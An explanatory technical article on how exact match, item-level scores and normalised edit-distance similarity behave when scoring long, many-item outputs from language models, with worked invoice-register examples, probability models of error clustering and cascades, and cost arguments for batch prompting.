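# Exact match and similarity metrics for long, many-item outputs from language models

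## What is being scored when one output holds many items?

A language model is a program that responds to a text, called a prompt, with more text. People often want a single response to hold many separate results, such as labels for 100 social media posts, a table of 500 rows taken from a PDF file, or a contract with a dozen clauses changed. Such a response is a batch-level output. An item is the smallest part of it that can be right or wrong by itself, such as a label, a cell or a record. To judge the output, an evaluator usually compares it with a reference, a version assumed to be correct, and reduces the comparison to a number. Most of the standard methods for doing this were developed for short answers or single translated sentences, and the same long, many-item output can score near the top of the scale on one method and near the bottom on another.

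### Why people ask for many items at once

People put many items in one request largely to save money. A request to a commercial model usually includes instructions as well as the input, such as category definitions, format rules and worked examples. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and they charge for the instructions in every request. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) put several numbered questions after one set of worked examples and had the model return answers with matching numbers. If each call carries b questions, N questions take N/b calls. With six questions per call, the token cost fell by up to a factor of five.

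Sending many items in one call appeals to businesses because it can save money. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the advertising company Teads in which a model tags advertisement titles by topic, sentiment and three other features. The instructions run to about 8,500 tokens and the median title to about 12 words, so 94% of the billed input tokens were repeated text. Sending 20 titles per call cut the cost by 89%. The output does not shrink in the same way, since 20 titles still need 20 records, which total about 2,600 tokens.

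The saving from putting several items in one call depends on how long the instructions are relative to the items. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, measured this on two tasks. Instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of sorting news stories by topic one at a time, but only 8.4% with 16 stories per call. For mathematics problems, the share fell from 90.1% to 53.2% with eight per call. These shares imply total savings of a little over half for the news stories and almost four fifths for the mathematics problems.

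Social scientists have the same incentive. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables, one text and one variable at a time, takes 400,000 calls. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, point out that 25 texts per prompt, with all four variables in the same prompt, bring this down to 4,000. They estimate that the bill for a mid-priced model drops from about $337 to under $50. Their own tests went up to 1,000 tweets in one prompt, with the model returning one long list of labels. (Whether the labels get worse as the batch grows is a separate matter.)

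Providers have since made repeated instructions cheaper through caching, in which they store the processed instructions and reuse them. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million tokens of ordinary input and $1 per million for cached input. Caching weakens the case for batching, but batching can still save money. On the models where Koralewski and colleagues could combine the two, putting 20 titles in each call cut the cost by a further 52–57% after the savings from caching.

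Batch prompting is different from the "batch" services that providers sell, which process many separate requests later at a discount, typically 50%. If each request concerns one item, each output still holds one item, and none of the scoring problems below arise.

The other reason for long outputs is that some tasks require them. In *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system reads a document and fills in a form with fixed fields. The 100 documents require 144,141 values in total, including 3,986 for a single report of investment holdings. Similarly, someone who asks for the whole of an edited file receives every line, including those that should not have changed. Current models can return outputs this long. GPT-6 Astra can return up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Anthropic's *Legacy models* page gives the same limit for Claude Opus 5, and 300,000 tokens through the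 company's batch service.

### Exact match, similarity and item-level scores

Exact match, the simplest score, is 1 if the whole output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, defines equal strings as having the same characters in the same order. The suite also has a "quasi-exact" version, which first lower-cases the model's text and strips out whitespace, punctuation and articles. Such rules, called normalisation, remove harmless differences before the comparison, so that "1,200" and "1200" count as the same. Which differences are harmless depends on the data, since deleting punctuation would also make "12.00" match "1200".

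Exact match is one kind of all-or-nothing score, which gives no credit unless every required part is right. It became well known as a score for short answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016), a reading comprehension test, used it to compare a model's answer with several human answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Even on these short answers, when one human's answers were scored against the others', exact match was only 77.0%, while a score based on shared words was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Such differences can make an answer fail exact match even when it agrees on the facts, and a table of 100 records has many more places for them to occur.

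A similarity metric scores how much two texts overlap, from 0 to 1. Edit similarity is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count shared words and sequences of words. All of these metrics can be computed without splitting the texts into records.

For an item-level score, the evaluator pairs each item in the output with an item in the reference, checks each pair, and reports the share that is right. Often the figure is an F1 score, which balances the share of produced items that are right against the share of required items that the model produced. Published work uses these terms loosely. For example, *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a test of reading forms, names exact match as its main metric but applies it to one field at a time after normalisation, so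 the metric is an item-level score with a strict check on each item.

### Five outputs, one score

Suppose the reference is a register of 100 invoices. Each record is one line of 20 characters, counting the newline, and has five words: an invoice number, a customer, a country, a month and a four-digit amount. A typical line is "017 Lee UK May 1200". The reference has 2,000 characters and 500 words. Five models return five different outputs.

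| Output | How it differs from the reference | Exact match, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | One digit of one amount is wrong | 0 |
| B | One record is missing | 0 |
| C | The first and second halves have changed places | 0 |
| D | All 100 amounts are wrong | 0 |
| E | All amounts are right but have another format: "1,200" for "1200" | 0 |

All five score zero, but a sensible user would treat them differently. E is correct, and at worst someone has to delete the commas before loading it into a program. C is also correct, since every record carries its own invoice number and a spreadsheet can sort them. D is useless as a record of money, even though 400 of its 500 words are right and it looks like the reference at a glance. A and B lie in between, because each gets 99 of the 100 invoices right and the importance of the remaining one depends on how the output is used. A wrong digit is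 a minor problem in a rough monthly summary, but in a payment run it sends someone the wrong amount.

Even the verdict on C depends on the format. Pipal and colleagues had their models return a bare list of labels in the order of the tweets. Swapping the halves of such a list would attach every label to the wrong tweet. Koralewski and colleagues guarded against this by numbering each advertisement and having the model copy the number into its record, so a program can match records to advertisements even when the response is reordered or incomplete.

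The five outputs are invented, but each resembles errors seen in practice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) reports an error much like A's, in which a meeting transcript gave a target market of "15 to 35 years" and a model filled in "25 to 35". The field was present and well formed, so only a check against the transcript would catch the error. The paper also reports a milder form of D on a large scale. On its text documents, most of the 21 models got the structure of the form almost entirely right, but between 17% and 31% of the values inside it were wrong. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business documents, reports errors like B's. On long documents, systems drop entire records far more often than they misread them. The paper's explanation is that most systems cannot work through a long document in one pass, and those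 that have no way to process it in stages stop early.

### Three choices behind every score

Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* that many seemingly separate metrics for structured outputs share the same construction. It has three parts: a way of comparing two units, a rule for matching units in the output to units in the reference, and a sum over the matched pairs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their examples were structures such as parsed sentences and event records, but the description also fits tables and lists well.

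The choice of unit determines how much an error lowers the score. Output D has 0 of 100 records right but 400 of 500 words right, or 80%, and both figures are valid. Another benchmark called *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with sports results. Models produced well-formed output in 27 of 30 attempts, yet the pass rate was 12.5%, because the scorer judged whole lists of athletes and penalised differences in structure even where the individual values were largely correct. Choosing the unit also means choosing what counts as equal, which depends on normalisation. Removing the commas from the amounts in output E raises the number of correct records from 0 to 100.

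The scores for C and B depend on how records are matched to the reference. None of C's records match when compared line by line, but all 100 match when paired by invoice number. For B, a line-by-line comparison gives 99 matches if the last record is missing, but none if the first is missing, because every later record then sits one line too high. Benchmark designers have defensible reasons for disagreeing about whether order should count. Singh and colleagues give no credit for a correct value in the wrong position of a list, because they consider order part of the task for things like the turns of a conversation, though they concede that the rule is too harsh on lists without a natural order. Barzelay and colleagues pair table rows by their contents, so that a model isn't penalized for reading them in a different order.

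The last choice is how to combine the item-level results into one score. A scores 99% when averaged over records, but 0 if every record must be right. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra reached an average F1 of 96.3% on individual values, but only 59 of the 100 documents had no errors. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for wholly correct documents in its score because finer-grained scores can stay high even when every document contains a few small errors.

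Combining scores also requires deciding how to count outputs that fail outright. In tests by Ferguson and colleagues, models passed 4.6% of all fields, but 72.9% when counting only outputs that a program could read and that followed the required form. The gap comes largely from company filings with 369 fields each, for which no model produced a usable output.

Singh and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.4 outputs on 5,000 text records under several of these choices. The score was 0.486 when the whole answer had to match, 0.825 when each value had to match exactly, and 0.887 when a value earned partial credit for shared words. Plain exact match is the extreme setting of all three choices, because it treats the entire text as one unit, which leaves only one pair to match and nothing to average.

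### How common exact matching is

Exact matching is still the most common way to check outputs in benchmarks where a system has to find or compute something from tabular data. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) lists it for 14 of the 23 benchmarks in its overview, sometimes alongside other checks. According to the paper, exact matching often requires some cleaning first, to allow for lists in a different order or for differences in format such as "16€" and "16.00".

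However, that count overstates how often benchmarks apply exact match to long outputs. Most of the 14 benchmarks expect a single value or the result of a database query, for which exact match is reasonable. The newer tests of document extraction, which require hundreds or thousands of values, mostly compare outputs field by field. Zhang and colleagues report both the field-level score and the share of perfect documents, which estimates how many documents a user could accept without corrections.

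## How fast does exact match fall as the output grows?

Under exact match, one wrong item makes the whole output count as wrong, so the chance of a match falls as items are added. Let p be the probability that a single item is right, which includes being present, in the right position and in the agreed format. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one item doesn't change the odds for the others, all n items are right with probability p^n. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent in industrial use, applies this formula to lists such as a bill of materials. At 90% accuracy per item, a list of ten items has a 35% chance of having no errors.

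| Item accuracy p | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The exact match rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n(1 − p), because p^n is close to e^(−n(1−p)) when errors are rare. An output with one expected error is perfect about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 items at 99% accuracy or 1,000 items at 99.9%.

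Item accuracy has to be 0.5^(1/n) for an output of n items to have an even chance of being perfect. That is 93.3% for 10 items, 99.3% for 100, 99.86% for 500, and 99.98% for the investment report in ExtractBench Pro, which has 3,986 values. The item error rate can be at most about 0.69/n, so it has to halve when the output doubles in length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the same equation for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete without error with probability at least s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, but would barely affect scores on a test made of short tasks. The derivation assumes that accuracy is constant, steps are independent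 and the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

### When some outputs are easier than others

Suppose a model reads invoices in batches of 100 items. Half of the batches come from clean scans, where it gets every item right, and half come from poor scans, where it gets 98% right. The mean accuracy is 99%, and raising that to the power 100 gives a 37% chance that a batch is perfect. But all of the clean batches and 13% of the poor ones are perfect, which makes 57% overall. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of p^n over batches is at least as large as the mean accuracy to the power n, because the curve x^n bends upwards. The same number of errors lowers exact match less when the errors fall in fewer outputs.

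Differences in difficulty between the items of one output have the opposite effect. If every batch contains 98 items that the model always gets right and two that it gets right half the time, the mean accuracy is again 99%, but only 25% of batches are perfect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses a similar distinction to argue that long outputs are not bound to fail. It divides the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which carry the long-range connections of the text, and the rest. Each group has its own error rate, so the chance of a correct output is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). If e_non is close to zero, this chance depends on the number of key tokens, and adding other tokens lowers it only slightly.

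A standard way to model variation between outputs is the beta-binomial distribution. Each output gets its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its items are independent given that accuracy. The mean accuracy is α/(α+β), and the chance that all n items are right is

α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+n−1)/(α+β+n−1).

The first factor is the mean accuracy. The second is the chance that another item is right given that the first one was. It is higher than the first factor because a right answer is some evidence that the output is an easy one. The factors rise towards 1 as right answers accumulate. The sum α+β controls how strongly errors cluster, since the correlation between two items in the same output is 1/(α+β+1). When the sum is very large, the formula approaches p^n. When it is near zero, nearly every output is entirely right or entirely wrong, so the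 share of perfect outputs approaches the item accuracy.

The model is also used elsewhere in language model evaluation. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts at the same question, where the chance of success varies by question. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to repeated model judgments, and finds that a plain binomial model, which ignores the correlation, underestimates the total error rate in all 42 settings tested.

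Clustering can greatly raise the predicted chance of a perfect table. For a table of 15 rows with a mean row accuracy of 0.537, that chance is 0.537^15 under independence, or about 0.01%. If α is 0.537 and β is 0.463, it is 0.537/1 × 1.537/2 × 2.537/3 × … × 14.537/15, or about 17%. The chance also falls much more slowly with length. For large n the formula declines roughly as n^(−β), so a table of 150 rows would still be perfect about 6% of the time.

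The figure of 0.537 comes from *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark in which web agents compile tables. GPT-5.5 had a row F1 of 53.7% and got 19.3% of the tables entirely right. Row F1 only approximates row accuracy, because it also penalises surplus rows, and the tables vary in size, so the closeness of 17% to 19.3% shouldn't count as a successful fit. The evidence against independence is much clearer, because independence would predict a success rate of only 0.7% even for tables of eight rows, the smallest in the benchmark.

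Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors on ExtractBench Pro must also be concentrated in a minority of documents. Its average F1 was 96.3%. If errors were independent at that rate, a document with 18 values would have about an even chance of being perfect. The documents average more than 1,400 values, although they differ widely in size, yet 59 of the 100 were perfect.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, measures this concentration directly. The task is to copy a long text of random words while replacing some of them according to a list of rules. The statistical model gives each request its own difficulty, in addition to the effects of text length, number of rules and the other settings. For GPT-4o mini, this difficulty has a standard deviation of about 3.5 (variance 12.4) on the log-odds scale for keeping its place in the text. If GPT-4o mini keeps its place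 for 99% of words on a typical request, it does so for about 75% on a request one standard deviation harder and 99.97% on a request one standard deviation easier. The texts are artificial and the seven models are mostly small, so the size of the spread may not carry over to invoices or contracts.

### When one error leads to another

Errors can cluster because some inputs are harder, or because an early error in an output makes later ones more likely. Separating these two causes requires changing the earlier answers and seeing what happens to the later ones, since a simple correlation between errors cannot distinguish them.

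Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the main test, models of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy per turn were constant, a 50% chance of 15 correct turns in a row would correspond to about 95.5% accuracy on each turn, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first.

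The experiment counts a turn as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Otherwise, a single error would carry into every later total. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which suggests that length itself has an effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even for the large models, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

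Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one response. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the constant-rate formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. It is unclear how well reasoning prevents the effect in a long list, where a model may reason once and then write hundreds of items in a row.

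*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with one long correct answer, such as multiplying matrices or translating a DNA sequence into its complementary letters. A program checked each unit of the answer, such as a matrix entry or a letter. Models were more accurate early in an answer than late. Where 15% of the earlier units were wrong, a later unit had only about a 50% chance of being right. Part of this association between earlier and later errors must come from weak models and hard inputs, which produce errors throughout. The scoring also adds to it because it compares units by position, so one skipped letter can make most of the later letters count as wrong.

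Amit and colleagues therefore also edited the model's partial answers on the DNA task, where each letter depends only on the matching letter of the input. They corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones, then had the model continue. Corruption lowered later accuracy, and repair raised it by a smaller amount. The correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th letter. For this task at least, accuracy falls over a long answer mostly because of the errors already in it.

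A later, smaller test suggests that the kind of item matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and noted whether the code had appeared before. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by ten in one of the model's earlier lines, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value. The additions, which use only the current record, had a roughly steady error rate of 0.4% to 0.5% per step in undisturbed runs, although the data do not rule out that the rate doubled. Most items in a batch of independent labels resemble the additions, but a record number that the model has to count for itself resembles the running count, so one slip could shift every number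 after it.

Losing one's place in the input has a similar effect. Kutomanov re-examined the GPT-4o mini answers from an earlier study that had compared them with the reference line by line. At most 16% of the recorded failures were wrong replacements in the right place. The others came from skipped, repeated or truncated passages, or from the line-by-line comparison failing after such a passage.

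Such cascades don't lower the exact-match rate, because an output has already failed at its first error. The chance of a perfect output is the product of each item's accuracy given that every earlier item was right. Suppose a model is 99% accurate until its first error and 50% accurate from then on. It still gets 37% of its 100-item outputs entirely right, the same as if errors didn't affect later items. But its average item accuracy drops to 81%, and 0.81^100 is less than one in a billion. *Toward Epistemic Stability* warns that model errors are not independent, and suggests that a cascade can push the success rate below p^n. In this example, the rate is far above p^n if p is the average accuracy in the same outputs. The rate can fall below p^n if p was measured separately, such as in a test where the model answered each item on its own.

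Accuracy before the first error can also change with length, and then even the best p from a short test predicts accuracy on longer outputs poorly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026, *A Model of Errors in Transformers*) tested whole-answer accuracy on eight tasks, including reversing lists and adding long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All three models reasoned before answering. A formula with a constant, independent error rate per token did not fit the results well. Raju and Netrapalli propose instead that small inaccuracies in the model's attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use) add up over the text, and that the answer fails once their total crosses a threshold. On this account, accuracy stays close to 100% up to a certain length and then falls as a power of length.

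That curve fitted most of the results but failed completely to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition. It fitted there too once the prompt prescribed a specific method of adding. The good fit does not establish the mechanism, and the tasks are much more uniform than a set of business records. Still, the curve shows why extrapolating with p^n is risky. An error rate measured where the curve is flat would make long outputs look easier than they are, and one measured where it is steepest would make very long outputs look harder.

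### How much information a pass-or-fail score discards

An evaluator who records only whether the whole output was right learns less about the model than one who checks every item. Fisher information puts a number on the difference. It measures how precisely a result pins down an unknown quantity, in this case the item accuracy p. For a pass-or-fail result, it is the squared rate at which the chance of passing changes with p, divided by the variance of the result. One item carries 1/(p(1−p)), so n independent items carry n/(p(1−p)). For the whole output, the chance of passing is p^n, its rate of change is n·p^(n−1) and the variance is p^n(1−p^n). Dividing the information in the single result by the information in the n item scores gives

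n·p^(n−1)·(1−p)/(1−p^n).

| Item accuracy, 100 items | Expected errors per output | Perfect outputs | Information kept by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 3% |

When an output has 100 items and per-item accuracy p is 99.9%, almost every failed output has exactly one error, so knowing that it failed is nearly as informative as knowing the number of errors. At 95%, an output typically has about five errors, and exact match records the same failure whether there were two or ten. Exact match would then need about 32 times as many outputs to estimate p as precisely as item scores do. This ratio assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, 100 items from one output carry less information than 100 independent items, which also affects standard errors.

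Exact match is worst at distinguishing models when scores are close to zero, and it can make ranking them impossible. If two models with item accuracies of 90% and 95% are each tested on 50 outputs of 100 items, the first makes about 500 errors and the second about 250, so the second is clearly better. But the second has a 74% chance of producing no perfect output, and the first almost certainly produces none, so their exact match scores would tie at zero in about three tests out of four.

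Real benchmarks have come close to this. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on compiling tables from the web, one of them a list of 533 concerts, and counted a table as a success only if nothing was missing, wrong or superfluous. Most systems scored near 0%, and the best scored 5.1%, or roughly ten of the 200 tables. People working alone scored 20%. Yet item-level F1 could approach 80% when a system had enough attempts. The success rate fairly measured whether anyone could use the tables unchecked, but it could hardly distinguish one weak system from another.

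Scores near zero also hide progress. If a model's item accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%, exact match on 100 items goes from almost zero to 0.6% and then to 37%. This pattern is central to a dispute over whether models acquire abilities suddenly. The curve of perfect outputs against length also doesn't show why models fail. Serval points out that a constant error rate produces the same kind of decline as a rising one, so distinguishing them requires step-by-step scores.

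Exact match becomes much more useful when item accuracy is close to 100%. Models with item accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by only 0.09 percentage points, but their rates of perfect 100-item outputs are about 90% and 99%. Someone correcting failures by hand would have to fix about one output in ten from the first model and one in a hundred from the second. Detecting the difference still takes a fairly large test, since in 50 outputs the first model would be expected to fail about five times and the second once or not at all.

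## What does an edit-distance score say about a long output?

Edit similarity is based on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

### Computing the distance

A program finds the distance by filling in a table. Cell M(i, j) holds the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Reducing i characters to nothing takes i deletions, so M(i, 0) = i, and likewise M(0, j) = j. Every other cell depends on three neighbours:

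M(i, j) = min( M(i−1, j−1) + c, M(i−1, j) + 1, M(i, j−1) + 1 )

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of the first text equals the j-th of the second, and 1 otherwise. The first option keeps or substitutes a character, the second deletes one, and the third inserts one.

Suppose the reference is a list of four labels, YNNY, and the model leaves out the first and returns NNY.

| | (empty) | N | N | Y |
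|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| N | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The distance is in the bottom right corner. Tracing the choices back from there gives the edits, here three matches and the deletion of the first Y. Comparing position by position would find a match only in the second position.

The same procedure works with words or whole lines as the unit. Changing "1200" to "1300" takes one character edit, and changing it to "9876" takes four, but each change is a single word edit. Neither count reflects the size of the error in money, since "1201" and "9200" are both one edit away from "1200" with either unit.

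### Dividing by a length

An edit distance of 20 means little without the length of the texts, so evaluators divide it by a length and subtract the result from 1. The distance is at least the difference between the two lengths and at most the longer length (Bilardi and Schimd, 2022, *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance*). Dividing by the longer length therefore always gives a score between 0 and 1, while dividing by the reference length can give a negative score. For example, if the reference has 2,000 characters and the model writes 10,000, the distance is at least 8,000 and the score is −3 or lower.

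Dividing by the sum of the lengths keeps the score in range but squeezes it upwards. Two texts of equal length with no characters in common have a distance equal to that length, so they score 0.5. One variant avoids this by allowing only insertions and deletions, which makes a substitution cost two edits. The score is then twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the sum of the lengths. A common subsequence is a series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. (ROUGE-L, a summarisation metric, also uses common subsequences.)

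A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only for identical texts, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus that from y to z. Raw edit distance meets these conditions. Fisman and Meirom (2026), in *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity*, note that dividing it by the longer length, the shorter length or the sum of the lengths generally breaks them. For example, when divided by the longer length, the distance from "ab" to "aba" is 1/3, and so is the distance from "aba" to "ba". These add up to 2/3, but "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart, so the distance between them is 1. Dividing by the sum of the lengths also violates the triangle inequality here, since 1/5 + 1/5 is less than 1/2. Dividing by the reference length makes the distance asymmetric.

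Fisman and Meirom list three normalised distances that remain metrics. The generalized edit distance, 2d/(n + m + d), is the simplest to compute from the edit distance d and the two string lengths, n and m.

| Normalisation | Range of the score | Equal-length texts with nothing in common | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Reference length | Can be negative | 0 | No |
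| Sum of lengths | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Generalized edit distance | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | Yes |

Whether the distance is a metric hardly matters when an evaluator compares one output with one reference. It matters more when the evaluator compares several runs, because if the distance isn't a metric, two runs can both be close to the reference and yet completely different from each other, as "ab" and "ba" are. For scoring, the range matters more, and a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the divisor.

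### Scores for the five registers

These are the scores for the five versions of the 100-invoice register, divided by the longer text.

| Output | Character edits | Character score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong digit | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.998 |
| B: one record missing | 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C: halves swapped | At most about 1,300 | At least 0.35 | Near 0 |
| D: all amounts wrong | 100 to 400 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
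| E: commas in all amounts | 100 | 0.952 | 0.80 |

The scores for A and B are reasonable measures of how much text needs correcting. C has the lowest score even though every record is right. Edit distance has no operation for moving a block, so the program must either delete 1,000 characters and insert them again elsewhere, or overwrite the register line by line. Overwriting takes fewer edits because the spaces and line breaks are in the same places in every record, and two of the three digits match in almost every invoice number. These matches alone give C a score of at least 0.35. Chance matches in the other fields would raise it to perhaps 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the data. Under the variant without substitutions, C scores at least 0.5 because half of the register is still in order.

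D, which is useless as a record of money, scores at least 0.80. If each amount has one wrong digit, D scores 0.95, almost the same as the correct output E. If the edit distance is measured in words, D and E tie. Removing the commas before the comparison would raise E to 1, and sorting the lines by invoice number would do the same for C. But an evaluator who knows the format well enough to make these adjustments could also compare the records one by one.

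### The same error matters less in a longer output

One wrong character lowers the score by 1/L, where L is the length of the text. The same wrong digit in an invoice amount therefore lowers the score by 0.005 in a register of ten invoices, 0.0005 in one of 100 and 0.0001 in one of 500, although the payment is wrong by the same amount each time. All three scores round to 1.00 at two decimals.

The effect also depends on how wordy the format is. If the register of 100 invoices were a JSON file that repeated the field names in every record and used 100 characters per invoice, it would have 10,000 characters, and Output D, with all 400 digits wrong, would score at least 0.96 instead of 0.80. Two models that make identical mistakes can therefore get different scores because one was asked for a wordier format.

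Length has no such effect when the number of errors grows in proportion to the output. At one wrong digit per 100 invoices, the score is 0.9995 for both 100 and 10,000 invoices, while the chance of an exact match falls towards zero. Edit similarity measures the density of errors. Fisman and Meirom, who compare infinite sets of words, make this a formal requirement. If a fixed number of edits is always enough, the distance in the limit should be zero. This requirement makes sense for comparing general patterns but is poorly suited to checking a payment run.

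An evaluator can recover the number of edits by multiplying the length by (1 − score), so a score of 0.9995 on 2,000 characters means one edit. This doesn't work on an average of scores from outputs with different lengths. Publishing the raw distance and the length next to the score avoids the problem.

### Random answers score well above zero

If a model guesses 100 yes/no labels by tossing a coin, about half of them will be right. Its edit similarity will be higher than one half, because the edit-distance calculation can insert and delete labels to line up matching stretches.

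Mathematicians have studied this effect since the 1970s through the longest common subsequence. Chvátal and Sankoff showed that for two random binary strings of length n, the expected length of this subsequence divided by n approaches a constant as n grows (Li, Ren and Wen, 2025, *Expected Length of the Longest Common Subsequence of Multiple Strings*). The constant's exact value is still unknown, but *A curated collection of optimization constants* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) gives a lower bound of 0.7927 and an upper bound of 0.8263. It also lists an improved lower bound of 0.7997 from March 2026, marked as unverified. *Longest common subsequences in binary sequences* (2013) reports a computed ratio of about 0.811 for strings of 16,384 symbols. Two long, unrelated sequences of coin tosses therefore have about four fifths of their symbols in common, in the same order.

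The standard edit score is lower than this share because labels outside the common subsequence can require up to two edits per position. If γ is the Chvátal–Sankoff constant, the average distance per symbol lies between 1 − γ and 2(1 − γ). Bilardi and Schimd measured this distance on 512 pairs of random binary strings with 32,768 symbols each and found 0.288 edits per symbol, which is a score of 0.71. *Upper bounds on the average edit distance between two random strings* (Rosenfeld, 2024) reports proven bounds that put the average score for very long strings between 0.684 and 0.826.

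More labels mean a lower floor. The last column of this table comes from Bilardi and Schimd's simulations, converted from distances to scores.

| Equally likely labels | Accuracy by position | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The floor approaches zero as the number of labels grows. *Polylogarithmic Approximation for Edit Distance and the Asymmetric Query Complexity* (Andoni, Krauthgamer and Onak, 2010) includes a lemma showing that with k symbols, the longest common subsequence of two random strings is very unlikely to reach 5/√k of their length. This bound is informative only for more than 25 symbols, but it applies to, for example, a large vocabulary of equally likely words. Real outputs tend to be less varied than random strings, which raises the floor. If 90% of the labels in both lists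 are "no", random lists agree in 82% of positions on average, and the edit score of two lists of equal length is never below their agreement by position.

The floor also depends on how a model guesses when it ignores the texts it is labelling. If the reference has 50 yeses and 50 noes, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy by position and an edit similarity of 0.50, since each "no" takes one substitution. A model that picks each answer at random with equal probability has the same expected accuracy but an edit similarity of around 0.7.

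These figures are for very long strings, and shorter ones score slightly lower. With four symbols, the average score in the simulations was 0.461 at a length of 256 and 0.483 at 262,144. An evaluator can estimate the floor for a particular task by shuffling the reference many times and scoring the shuffled copies. If the floor for a list is 0.70, an output that scores 0.85 is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Biologists have a similar problem when checking whether two DNA fragments come from the same source, and Bilardi and Schimd describe comparing the observed distance with the distance expected between random strings.

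### One missing label

Suppose a model omits the first of 100 labels and gets the rest right. Restoring the missing label takes one insertion, so the edit similarity is 0.99. But if a program then assigns the labels to the texts in order, each text but the last gets the label of the text after it. With two equally common labels in random order, only about half of the texts get the right label.

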